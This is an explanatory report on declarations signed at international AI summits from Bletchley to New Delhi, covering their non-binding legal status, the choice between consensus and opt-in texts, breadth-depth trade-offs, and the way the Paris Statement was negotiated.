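# Voluntary signature of declarations at international AI summits

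## What AI summit declarations are and what a signature means

An AI summit declaration is a short political text in which governments set out shared views and intentions about artificial intelligence at an international meeting. Officials negotiate the wording, and each government then decides whether to sign. The declaration is not legally binding. The meetings have no charter or voting rule, so other governments cannot outvote one that dislikes the wording.

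### The summits and their declarations

The summit series began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government called the meeting an AI Safety Summit and focused it on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Governments acknowledged in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

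South Korea and the UK co-chaired the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Its two main texts were the Seoul Declaration, which leaders issued on 21 May, and a longer Ministerial Statement, which ministers from a larger group of countries issued the next day. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains both. The agenda now included innovation and "inclusivity" as well as safety. In these texts, "inclusivity" mostly means spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries and to people who lack access to it.

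France moved further from the original subject. The main text of its AI Action Summit in February 2025, the Paris Statement, covered digital divides, AI in the public interest, jobs and energy use. Its one paragraph on safety is three sentences long (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). India then hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first summit in the series to be held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

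| Summit | Date | Main declaration | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Safety risks of frontier AI |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the Paris Statement) | Access to AI, public-interest AI, work, energy, global governance |
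| New Delhi | 18–19 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit Declaration (the New Delhi Declaration) | Access to AI resources, skills, economic growth, trusted AI |

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

Governments and companies also signed a declaration on the safety and security of frontier models outside the numbered summit series, at a meeting in Paris on 9 November 2026. The French presidency published it in the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories returned to the subject of Bletchley and planned a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks.

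The subject changed from one host to the next, so the declarations are not a series of increasingly strong commitments on a single question. A government that signed at both Bletchley and New Delhi endorsed two quite different things.

### Why the declarations are not treaties

A document is a treaty only if the states that made it intended it to bind them. In *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Schachter (1977) wrote that international lawyers generally agree on this. Governments often don't state their intention, so lawyers look for outward signs of it.

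The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that works on codifying international law, is now examining the signs that an agreement is or isn't legally binding. *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2025), by the commission's special rapporteur on the subject, draws these signs from court judgments and from governments' accounts of their own practice. Judges look first at the wording of the text. They have also considered the authority of the people who signed, clauses on entry into force or dispute settlement, whether the states ratified the text or registered it with the United Nations, and how the states behaved afterwards.

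A document's title does little to determine whether it is a treaty. Somalia and Kenya called a document about their sea border a "memorandum of understanding", but the International Court of Justice held that it was a treaty because it had a clause on entry into force, the ministers who signed it had their governments' authority to do so, and Kenya had asked the United Nations to register it. Qatar and Bahrain were bound by the minutes of a meeting because the minutes listed commitments. So calling a text a "declaration" does not by itself prevent it from being a treaty. Nor does a text become a treaty because a government describes it enthusiastically, as the UK government (2023) did when it announced the Bletchley text as a "world-first agreement". The Paris Call has two titles, since the Government of the Netherlands reproduced the same text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*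 (2026) and classed it as a "diplomatic statement".

A closer parallel to the AI declarations is the text on conduct in the South China Sea that China and the Southeast Asian states of ASEAN signed in 2002. It looked much like a treaty, with a preamble and signatures. It called the signatories "Parties", and in places they "undertake" to do things. An arbitral tribunal nonetheless found that it was not a binding agreement on settling disputes. Forteau recounts that much of the text reaffirmed duties the states already had or described what they "may explore", and that documents from the time of drafting showed its drafters had not meant to make law.

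The AI declarations look less like treaties than that one did. At Bletchley, governments "affirm", "recognise" and "resolve". The Seoul ministers "intend", "aim" and "plan". Their most specific promise, the thresholds pledge, was to identify the point at which the risks of frontier AI become severe, but they stated only "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit. In New Delhi, the signatories mostly "take note of" initiatives, which acknowledges them without adopting them. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, in *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

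None of the four main declarations uses the word "shall". Portugal told the United Nations that it expects non-binding texts to use "will" and "decide" where a treaty would use "shall" and "agree". The declarations also have no clauses on ratification, entry into force or the settlement of disputes. Where a treaty would have its final clauses, the signatories typically look forward to the next meeting.

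None of the four declarations, however, has a clause stating that it creates no legal obligations. The Commission's drafting committee proposes to treat such a clause as "normally sufficient" to identify what states intended, as its chair, Fife (2026), explained in *Non-legally binding international agreements*. The New Delhi declaration applies the term "non-binding" to various frameworks and guidelines, but not to itself. The legal status of all four therefore depends on the other signs, which the committee wants readers to weigh as a whole. Together, these suggest that the declarations are non-binding. There is also some direct evidence of what at least one signatory intended. Before the Paris summit, the European Commission told member states that the texts would take the form of a "non-binding instrument", according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement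 on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025).

The Paris Call is even further from treaty law. Companies signed it alongside governments, and even the Commission's draft definition of a non-binding international agreement covers only states and international organisations.

No parliament ratifies the declarations because ratification confirms a state's consent to be bound by a treaty, and the declarations are not binding. In Britain, the government must lay a treaty before both Houses for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, but according to the UK Parliament's *Treaty* guide, this duty applies only to legally binding agreements that need ratification. The Constitution Society's *Parliamentary Scrutiny of Treaties* notes that it does not cover memoranda of understanding and similar arrangements. A minister informed Parliament about the Bletchley Declaration in a written statement,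 which the UK Parliament published.

The European Union handles such texts through a procedure between the Commission and the member governments. The final version of the Paris Statement reached the Council, where those governments sit, on 4 February 2025. A written vote closed two days later with every delegation in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). Few treaties could move that quickly, but the procedure gives legislators no formal opportunity to object.

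### What a signature still does

A signature on such a text has little legal effect. The Institut de Droit International (1983), a private association of international lawyers, resolved that mere declarations of intent are "devoid of any legal import" unless they give rise to estoppel. Estoppel is the rule that stops a state from going back on a position when others have relied on it. Schachter gave the example of an informal deal among governments on how to divide seats on an international body. A government that took part in the deal and let others act on it might lose the right to challenge the resulting election. An AI declaration seems unlikely to produce such a case, because a state would have to show that it relied on something definite, and there is little definite in sentences about inclusive and trustworthy AI.

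Signing a declaration at every AI summit would not make the promises binding either. In the South China Sea case, China argued that a series of bilateral statements reinforced one another until they became binding. The tribunal disagreed, holding that repeating aspirations across many documents does not create a legal agreement.

Non-binding agreements can still have political effects. Schachter argued that a state that breaks one owes no reparation and faces no court, but that this does not free the state to act as if the agreement did not exist. He had in mind the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 countries from East and West set out principles for security and cooperation in Europe. Western delegations stressed that it created no legal commitment, and the signatories noted in the text that it was not eligible for registration as a treaty. Governments still cited it as evidence of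 what others had promised, as did Soviet dissidents, who founded the Moscow Helsinki Group in 1976 to monitor whether their government was keeping its word.

A signature on an AI declaration works in the same way, on a smaller scale. It puts a government on record and gives other governments, journalists and campaigners a sentence to quote back. Negotiators of later texts sometimes refer to earlier summits too. The Seoul leaders described their work as building on Bletchley. In the Paris Statement, governments commended both earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments that came out of them. The signatories of the Paris Call referred to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at Seoul. The New Delhi Declaration, however, does not mention Bletchley, Seoul or Paris.

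The record is more useful when a declaration's wording is specific. Anyone can ask the Seoul ministers what became of their thresholds pledge, because it had a subject and a rough date. There is no useful way to check whether a government has kept a promise to take note of a playbook.

### Kinds of text, and the people who negotiate them

Governments can issue a joint text in two basic ways. A consensus text goes out in the name of all participants, so any one of them can block it. The communiqués of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, traditionally take this form. An opt-in declaration goes out only in the name of the governments that choose to sign it, and a government that refuses cannot stop the others from issuing it.

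The declarations label their lists of names differently. The list under the Bletchley Declaration has the heading "The countries represented were", which does not distinguish attending from agreeing. The Paris list is of "signatory countries" and the New Delhi list is of "endorsing" countries and organisations. A draft from eight days before the New Delhi summit, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), has nearly final wording but leaves the number of countries blank and lists the endorsers as "A", "B" and "C". A government counts as a signatory if its name is on the published list, and nobody has to physically sign the document.

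Summits can also produce smaller texts alongside the main declaration. A subset statement is one that only some of the participating governments agree to. On the second day at Bletchley, leaders of ten countries and the European Union joined ten technology companies in a statement about testing models for safety (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023). A side text is a separate statement on one subject, open for signature alongside the main declaration. The Paris Statement applied only to civil uses of AI, according to a note in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), and France offered governments a separate declaration on human control over weapons that use AI.

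Sherpas and envoys do most of the work of preparing a summit and negotiating its text. A sherpa negotiates the text on behalf of a leader. The name is a play on the Himalayan guides who help climbers reach a summit. An envoy is appointed by the host to prepare the summit and win support for its outcomes. For the Geneva summit, the Swiss government has chosen Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025. Her title is Delegate, but she has an envoy's job. She is to help shape the summit's direction, bring in senior figures from Switzerland and abroad, and prompt ideas for what it might produce.

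### Variable geometry

Diplomats speak of variable geometry when different groups of governments take on different commitments within one process. The phrase comes from debates about European integration. By the mid-1990s the European Union had fifteen members and expected many more, and they did not all want the same things. Politicians responded with many slogans, which Alexander Stubb tried to classify in a 1996 article, *A Categorization of Differentiated Integration*. Stubb distinguished a multi-speed Europe, in which all members pursue the same goals but some arrive later, from a Europe à la carte, in which each member picks the policies it likes. He reserved "variable geometry" for a lasting separation, in which a core of states integrates further and the rest stay outside.

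The Schengen area is the familiar example. In 1985, five of the European Community's ten members agreed to abolish checks at their common borders. Most of the others joined over the following decades. Ireland never did, but it is still a full member of the European Union.

The phrase has a looser meaning at AI summits. The Schengen countries accepted binding rules within a Union whose basic treaties apply to every member, even those that opt out of other arrangements. The summits have no comparable set of shared obligations. A government that signs nothing gives up no rights, because there is no membership to lose, and one that signs a side text on weapons need not belong to any core group. In Stubb's terms, much of what happens at the summits is closer to à la carte.

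## Choosing between one text for all and several texts for some

Before drafting begins, the host of a summit has to decide whether to seek wording that every participant will accept or to let governments choose what to sign. These approaches include five main options, which differ mostly in who can block the text and in how outsiders learn of a disagreement.

| Form | In whose name it appears | Who can block it | How outsiders learn of a disagreement |
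|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus text | All participants | Any participant | Often they don't, because negotiators take out the disputed wording |
| Consensus text with a recorded dissent | All participants, except in marked paragraphs | Any participant | From a paragraph that names the dissenter |
| Chair's summary | The host | Only the host | From the host, if it chooses to mention it |
| One opt-in declaration | The governments that sign | Nobody | From the missing names |
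| Several texts of rising depth | A different group for each text | Nobody | From comparing the lists of names |

### Consensus texts, with and without a dissent

A consensus text carries the most weight if governments can agree on one. A reluctant government that has accepted the wording can't easily disown it later, and small countries have the same veto as large ones. But negotiators have to satisfy whichever government objects most, and the easiest way is to delete the disputed sentence or make it vague enough for both sides to accept.

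Vague wording can mislead people about how much the parties agree. In 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a statement of principles for relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The political scientist Alexander George called it a "pseudoagreement". Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, noted that it gave the false impression that the United States accepted the Soviet position on peaceful coexistence.

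Consensus can also collapse after the text is published, as happened at the G7 summit in Charlevoix, Quebec, in June 2018. The United States disagreed with the other six members over trade. The Japan Times (2018) reported that, after "heated" discussions, the leaders agreed on a joint communiqué promising to strive to reduce tariff barriers and to modernise the World Trade Organization. Justin Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister and host, told reporters that all seven leaders had joined it, according to Newsday. President Trump, who was by then flying to Singapore, announced on Twitter that he had told US officials not to endorse it. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto reported that the tweet came two hours after the communiqué, while Newsday reported that the two appeared at about the same time.

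KQED's *Trump Withdraws Endorsement of G-7 Communique Over Trudeau Statements* reproduces the tweet, in which Trump complained of "false statements" by Trudeau at a news conference and of Canadian tariffs. He did not object to any particular wording, so better drafting would probably not have kept his endorsement. The other leaders were left with a text issued in the name of seven governments, one of which had disowned it. With an opt-in declaration, Canada could have removed one name and left the other six governments' commitments unchanged.

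A year before Charlevoix, the G20 had handled American dissent in the open. The G20 was then a group of 19 large economies and the European Union, and it met in Hamburg in July 2017, soon after Trump had announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change. The G20 (2017) leaders dealt with climate in three paragraphs of their declaration:

- All the leaders said they "remain collectively committed to mitigate greenhouse gas emissions".
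- They then took note of the US withdrawal, and the United States set out its own position, including an offer to help other countries use fossil fuels "more cleanly and efficiently".
- Finally, "the Leaders of the other G20 members" called the Paris Agreement irreversible and agreed to a climate and energy action plan, which they attached.

The 2017 G20 declaration let members take on different commitments within a single document, an approach called variable geometry. Nineteen members made a commitment that the twentieth refused, and all twenty supported the rest. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, who hosted the summit, said that the communiqué clearly reflected the dissent and that she was glad the other 19 had agreed, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Merkel* (2017).

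Business groups were less impressed. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) pointed out that leaders had failed to find common language on climate despite long negotiations. The B20, the G20's business forum, welcomed having a joint declaration at all, but found that it "often only secures the status quo". Recording a dissent can make a joint document possible without making it more ambitious. It also gives the dissenter a paragraph to advertise its own policy. The method suits a summit with one dissenter and one disputed subject. If five governments each objected to a different passage, readers would struggle to work out who had agreed to what.

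### Chair's summaries

A host can avoid the need for agreement by writing a text itself, as Britain did at Bletchley in addition to the agreed declaration. Writing as chair, the UK government described the summit's discussions in its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It also published notes on the first day's roundtables, but stated in its *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) that they were not a British policy document, so they did not commit even the government that issued them.

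A chair's summary is quick to produce and hard to block, and it can cover subjects on which a joint text would be impossible. Its weakness is that nobody outside the host's team has to endorse it, and readers may not be able to tell who supported which points.

The chair's summary of the G7 summit at Kananaskis, Alberta, in June 2025 left out a disagreement between members. A Canadian official told reporters that Canada had dropped plans for a strong joint statement on Ukraine because the United States wanted to water it down. Ljunggren reported for Reuters that the wording agreed by the other six members would go into a statement by Mark Carney, the prime minister. In the G7 (2025) chair's summary, published the same day, Canada wrote that "G7 Leaders" were resolute in exploring ways to put pressure on Russia, including financial sanctions. It did not mention that the United States had resisted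 a stronger text, so someone who read only the summary would think this was the settled view of all seven.

### Separate texts and opt-in texts

The Ukraine dispute did not prevent the other agreements at Kananaskis, because Canada had not sought a single communiqué. With Charlevoix in mind, the hosts planned separate statements on specific issues so that Trump could not disown everything at once, according to Chatham House's *It's time to rethink the G7* (2025). People familiar with the plans told The Japan Times (2025) that the decision reflected wide disagreement between the United States and the other members on Ukraine and climate change.

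The leaders issued six joint statements, on subjects including critical minerals, artificial intelligence, quantum technology and wildfires (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The United States endorsed them (The Logic, 2025). However, Chatham House noted that Carney's priorities for the summit left out trade, climate change, global health threats and poverty. Issuing separate texts keeps a dispute over one from affecting the others, but it also makes it easy for a host to leave out contentious subjects.

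All seven members still had to agree to each Kananaskis statement, so these were small consensus texts on different subjects. Texts of rising depth instead cover the same subject, but each commits signatories to more than the last, and each government decides how far to go. On AI, a host might offer one text in which governments acknowledge a risk, another in which they promise to test models for it, and a third in which they promise to block any model that fails the test. The hosts at Seoul took a small step in this direction with separate texts for leaders and ministers.

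Each additional text takes diplomats' time. Thompson and Verdier describe a similar choice for treaties in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*. A single agreement is wasteful because it offers all states the same terms, however hard it is for each to comply. Tailored agreements reduce the waste, but states have to negotiate many of them.

A single opt-in declaration is a compromise between one text for all and several texts for some. The host negotiates only one text and can keep a sentence that one government would have deleted from a consensus text. However, an important government may not sign. Outsiders will notice its absence from the list, but they won't find an explanation in the text, whereas at Hamburg they could.

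### Why governments like informal texts

None of the five forms needs to be a treaty, and governments have good reasons to prefer informal agreements. Lipson argued that states use them to avoid formal and visible pledges, to get around the political obstacles to ratification, to reach agreement quickly and quietly, and to be able to change or abandon the agreement later.

One of his examples is SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified. In 1981 the State Department announced that the United States "would not undercut" the treaty if the Soviets did the same. President Reagan kept criticising it publicly, and when he later accused the Soviets of violations, he reserved the right to respond in proportion. His government gained some of the restraint of an arms treaty without asking the Senate for a vote, and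 it could leave whenever it wanted.

Informal texts have further advantages when a subject is new. Governments can agree on them before knowing which rules will work, and without giving an outside body the power to interpret their promises. Governments also keep more control over their own policy, which makes agreement easier when their interests differ.

Lipson's account doesn't fit AI summits perfectly, however. He thought informal agreements were useful partly because their promises were less visible than those in a treaty. Summit hosts want publicity, so they publish the declaration and usually a list of signatories. Signatories avoid ratification and stay free to change their minds, but no government can hide whether it signed or refused.

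### The trade-off between breadth and depth

A host that wants many signatures will be tempted to ask for little. Breadth is the number of governments that sign, and depth is how much the text asks of them. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) proposed a strict measure of depth, which is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By that measure, a government's promise to do what it had already planned has no depth, however ambitious it sounds.

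Downs and his colleagues were responding to scholars who had found that states mostly comply with treaties and concluded that enforcement doesn't matter much. They compared this reasoning to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has cut its rehearsals may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. Similarly, states may comply with treaties because they choose easy ones. A perfect record of compliance with an AI declaration would prove little unless compliance was difficult.

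In a simple model, two countries cut tariffs on each other's goods. Each country gains if both keep the deal, but gains more in the short run if it cheats. Only the threat that the other country will raise its own tariffs again for a while stops it from cheating. In one example, both countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. A 5 percent cut holds if a cheat can expect two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

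Governments that break an AI declaration face no agreed punishment beyond embarrassment. If the model is a fair guide, declarations can therefore shift governments only modestly from what they want to do anyway, unless no government gains by cheating, as when they only need to agree on a common format for test results.

Downs and colleagues also gave an example of governments reaching agreement by settling for shallow terms. Negotiators of the Mediterranean Plan, a scheme to reduce pollution in that sea, reached consensus by removing any meaningful restrictions on dumping, and they set up no way to enforce the limits that remained. Pollution increased, and Downs and colleagues called the plan "an embarrassing failure".

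One alternative is to start with a small group of willing states, which can set and enforce a higher standard. Downs and his co-authors suggested that this might explain why many deep agreements have few members. But they wrote "We do not know" on the question of whether states must choose between breadth and depth.

In a 1998 article, the same three authors went further and argued that agreements that start with few members tend to become deeper than those that start with many. In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) replied that this depends on the often unstated assumption that all members must adopt the same policy.

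Gilligan first showed how the assumption produces the trade-off. Suppose eleven states share a body of water and vote on one pollution limit for all of them. With majority voting, the middle state among those taking part gets the limit it prefers. If all eleven take part, that is the sixth-cleanest state. If only the five cleanest take part, it is the third-cleanest, and the limit is stricter. Each dirty state that joins moves the common limit towards its own preference.

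But a treaty doesn't need a common limit. If the dirty state can have a looser limit, the clean states have no reason to relax theirs. Gilligan built a model in which one state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member, and the treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts. In his numerical example, four states each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth emits 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the four cleaner states cuts the total to about 3.5 units, and including the fifth cuts it to about 2.2.

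The fifth state cuts its own pollution by only a third. But its cut makes the treaty more valuable to the others, so the proposer can ask them for deeper cuts before they would leave. Three of them pollute 0.11 units each, compared with 0.33 in the smaller treaty. The proposer pollutes slightly more than in the smaller treaty.

Gilligan acknowledged the limits of this result. The rule that every invited state must accept removes the temptation to free ride, that is, to enjoy the cleaner water while others make the cuts. In his example, the dirtiest state would be better off outside the treaty if the other four went ahead without it. It joins because its refusal would leave everyone without a treaty for the time being. An opt-in declaration has no such rule, so a government can refuse to sign and still benefit from the restrictions others accept.

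The trade-off also remains when members need the same policy. Gilligan's main example was European monetary union, since countries that share a currency share one money supply. AI commitments differ in how much uniformity they need. Governments can usefully spend different amounts on safety research, but the definition of severe risk that the thresholds pledge pointed towards has to be the same for everyone. A broader group may have to settle for a weaker definition.

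A single opt-in declaration gives all its signatories the same wording, so its host has to trade off stronger commitments against more signatories. The host can ease this trade-off by offering several texts or by writing different commitments into one text. Negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol took the second approach when they gave industrialised countries different limits on greenhouse gas emissions.

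Later researchers have also doubted that there is one simple trade-off. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, called the idea "probably misleading" because depth has several dimensions. For instance, a text can be specific and still commit its signatories to little. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argued that a large group's more varied preferences make deep cooperation harder in a first trade agreement, but expected the trade-off to disappear in follow-up agreements. AI summits may get little of this benefit, because each host has tended to choose a new topic.

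### A worked example with ten governments

A simple calculation can help compare these forms, using ten governments and commitments ranked by depth from 1 to 10. The first government will accept nothing deeper than level 1, the second nothing deeper than level 2, and so on to the tenth, which will accept level 10. Each government that signs a text adds as many units as the text's level, and if it signs several, only the deepest counts.

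A consensus text has to be acceptable to the most reluctant government, so it sits at level 1. All ten governments accept it, which yields 10 units. An opt-in text at level 5 loses the four governments with lower ceilings, but the other six sign it, which yields 30 units. A text at level 6 also yields 30, from five signatures, and no single text yields more. A text at level 10 yields only 10 units, all from one government. If the host offers a text at every level, each government signs the one at its own ceiling, and the total is 55 units.

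The host can get most of this gain with three texts instead of ten. Two texts, at levels 4 and 8, bring the total to 40, and three, at levels 3, 6 and 9, bring it to 45. The second text adds 10 units and the third adds 5, while the other seven add 10 together. If each text takes about as much work to negotiate, a host would probably stop at two or three.

The figure of 55 is also a maximum, reached only if every government signs the deepest text it could accept. A government that would have signed a level 5 text to avoid being left out may settle for level 2 if the host offers it. The example also treats ceilings as fixed, although a government might accept level 8 only if its rivals did too. Finally, the units measure what governments promise, which may not match what they do. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of world trade agreements, distinguishes the depth that states agree to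 on paper from the depth seen in their behaviour, and notes that the two may differ greatly.

A bigger problem with counting every government equally is that some host far more frontier AI development than others. Suppose the two most reluctant governments, with ceilings of 1 and 2, each host 45% of the world's frontier AI development, and the other eight host 1.25% each. These shares are invented, but real frontier development is also concentrated in very few countries.

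The table shows how much of that development each choice of texts would cover. The last column gives the average level of commitment across all frontier development, counting development in countries that sign nothing as zero.

| Texts on offer | Governments that sign something | Units | Frontier development covered | Average level across all development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus text at level 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.0 |
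| One opt-in text at level 5 | 6 | 30 | 7.5% | 0.4 |
| Opt-in texts at levels 4 and 8 | 7 | 40 | 8.75% | 0.5 |
| Opt-in texts at levels 1 and 5 | 10 | 34 | 100% | 1.3 |
| Opt-in texts at every level | 10 | 55 | 100% | 2.0 |

The level 5 text has six signatures out of ten and three times as many units as the consensus text, but it covers only 7.5% of frontier development. On the last measure, the weak consensus text scores more than twice as high. A host that wants to reduce risks from frontier models could easily pick the wrong form by counting signatures, or even units.

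Pairing a level 1 text with the level 5 text brings the two large developers back in without requiring the six more ambitious governments to give anything up, which is a good argument for layers. But 90% of development is still at level 1, and that share would reach only level 2 even with a text at every level.

For a host in this position, persuading the two reluctant governments matters more than the number of texts. With texts at every level, raising both of their ceilings by one would add only 2 units to the total of 55 but lift the average level from 2.0 to 2.9. The tenth government is already at the top of the scale, and raising the ceilings of the other seven by one instead would add 7 units but lift the average by only 0.1.

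## Negotiating the text through envoys and sherpas

A host that chooses an opt-in declaration still has to draft a text that the governments it most wants will sign. The AI summits have no rules for drafting one. Hosts seem to have borrowed methods from the G7 and the G20, where officials finish nearly all of a text before the leaders arrive. The public record is incomplete, and much of it comes from Brussels, because the European Commission needs the member governments' permission to endorse a declaration and its requests are documented.

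### From first draft to closed text

| Step | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | The host's team writes a text, sometimes after consulting working groups | Partly documented for Paris and New Delhi |
| Circulation to capitals | The host sends drafts to governments, which consult their ministries | Documented for Seoul, Paris and New Delhi |
| Written comments | Governments send back objections and alternative wording | Documented for Paris |
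| Sherpa meetings | Officials go through the draft together and bargain over disputed passages | Inferred from G7 and G20 practice |
| Bilateral persuasion | Envoys or ministers work on one reluctant government at a time | Reported for Bletchley and, on the last days, New Delhi |
| Last changes | The host alters or annotates single passages | Documented for Paris |
| Closing | The host declares the wording final and governments answer yes or no | Documented for Paris and New Delhi |

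Writing the first draft gives the host an advantage, because other governments then have to argue for any change. Anne Bouverot, who ran the preparations for the Paris summit as President Macron's envoy, had dismissed catastrophic risks from AI as "science fiction", according to Transformer's *Leaked*. The French draft barely mentioned such risks, and Transformer thought this came "from the top".

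Hosts also consult before they draft. Ahead of the Paris summit, Abhishek Singh of India's IT ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry chaired a working group on international AI governance. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* reports that the group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. The group met for seven months to look for points of consensus and map existing rules and institutions.

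The drafts then go to national governments. The Commission told the member states in November 2024 that it wanted to take part in the Paris summit, and ministers authorised it to negotiate on 2 December. According to the Council of the European Union, national officials discussed successive drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and could send written comments after each meeting. France was both the summit's host and one of the 27 governments the Commission was consulting.

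Negotiations for the Seoul summit were more hurried. The EU normally gives its permission twice, first to negotiate and then to endorse the finished wording. For Seoul it merged the two steps because the organisers had told the Commission late which documents they planned to offer for signature (Council of the European Union, 2024). The Commission submitted three texts on 13 May, eight days before the summit opened, which left member governments little time to ask for changes.

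The text of the Paris statement closed in the first week of February. The Council of the European Union's *Written Procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave governments about a day to reply, with the instruction "Please answer YES or NO". In their reply, governments could attach a statement of their own but could no longer propose wording. The Council extended the deadline twice, from noon to the early evening of 6 February.

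The EU governments voted without knowing who else would sign. Their copy of the text still began "Participants from XX countries". The United States decided the following week, too late to affect the EU's decision.

There is less evidence for sherpa meetings. In the G7 and G20, sherpas meet several times during the year. They put square brackets around disputed wording and then remove the brackets one at a time, often leaving the hardest for the last night. Officials who have worked this way have also worked on AI summits, so they probably brought some of the method with them. But brackets give a government less power to block an opt-in text. A G7 sherpa who refuses to remove one can hold up the whole communiqué, while the host of an AI summit can remove it without the objecting government's consent and see whether that government signs anyway.

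### Bletchley: persuading Beijing

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, appointed two envoys in the summer of 2023 to prepare the Bletchley summit. Matt Clifford was a technology investor who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds high-risk research. Jonathan Black came from the civil service. The Ditchley Foundation's *Jonathan Black* lists his posts as G7 and G20 sherpa, deputy national security adviser and senior Brexit negotiator, so he knew how governments negotiate a joint text.

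Clifford and Black spent weeks persuading Beijing to attend the summit and to sign the declaration. These were separate requests, since a government can attend without signing. Beijing had reason to hesitate over both, because the host was a close American ally and the United States had tightened its controls on exports of AI chips to China two weeks before the summit.

Sunak also had to defend the invitation to China at home, where his predecessor, Liz Truss, urged him to withdraw it. He answered that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, and the British government listed China under the declaration.

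The wording probably made this easier. At Bletchley, governments resolved to build policies based on risk, while recognising that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances". China, the United States and the EU could each accept that sentence without changing any domestic rules. Because it suited all three, it may not have been a concession to China. If it was, Britain, as host, gave up little, because it wanted a shared acknowledgement of danger more than common regulation.

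### Paris: three versions of one text

The Paris Statement is the best case for studying the last stages of a negotiation, because three versions of it are public. Transformer published the first, a leaked draft dated 30 January 2025, the day before the last of the three EU meetings. The second is in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February. The third, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), is the text the French presidency gave to the press on the final day of the summit.

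| Part of the text | Leaked draft, 30 January | EU copy, 7 February | Press copy, 11 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | No note | A note limits the text to civil uses | Same note |
| 1. Opening | "XX countries" | "XX countries" | "over 100 countries" |
| 2. General approach | – | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 3. Priorities and actions | Founders of the public interest platform not named | Not named | A note names nine founders |
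| 4. Governance | Signatories take note of discussions elsewhere | Signatories "have worked towards a mapping" of the field | Signatories take note again; a note qualifies "multistakeholder" |
| 5. Trust and safety | – | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 6. Future meetings | – | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The body of the text barely changed in twelve days, and even its mistakes remained. In all three versions, the signatories want to learn about jobs "though the creation of network of Observatories", where the drafters must have meant "through". If the French made any large concessions, they made them before 30 January.

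One sentence in the fourth paragraph did change, and then it changed back. The EU copy mentions a "mapping", which seems to refer to the working group that Singh and Verdier had chaired. Signing that sentence meant sharing in the credit for the group's work, and perhaps in its conclusions, though only 29 states had taken part. In the press copy, the signatories only "take notes of" discussions in other forums. The leaked draft has the same error, "notes" for "note", which suggests that somebody restored the old sentence instead of writing a new one.

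The French seem to have made this edit to the body of the text after 27 EU governments had approved it. The governments voted on 6 February, and the Council's copy of the next day, which it described as carrying only a "minor update in the title", still contained the mapping sentence. EU approval did not prevent later changes to the text, at least when they weakened it.

### What the footnotes do

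France made most of the other visible changes in footnotes. A footnote is easier to agree on than a new sentence because nobody has to renegotiate the paragraph above it. All the Paris footnotes narrow the text, each in a different way.

The first note, attached to the word "Statement" in the title, restricts the text to "civil applications and use of AI only". Transformer printed the leaked draft without the note, but notes can drop out when a website reproduces a document, so the draft may already have included it. The note affects the fourth paragraph, where the signatories call for reflection on respect for humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. A campaigner might have quoted that passage against a signatory's use of AI in targeting, but the signatory can now reply that the statement does not cover military uses. The note also separates the statement from the declaration on weapons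 that France offered in Paris, so signing one implies nothing about the other.

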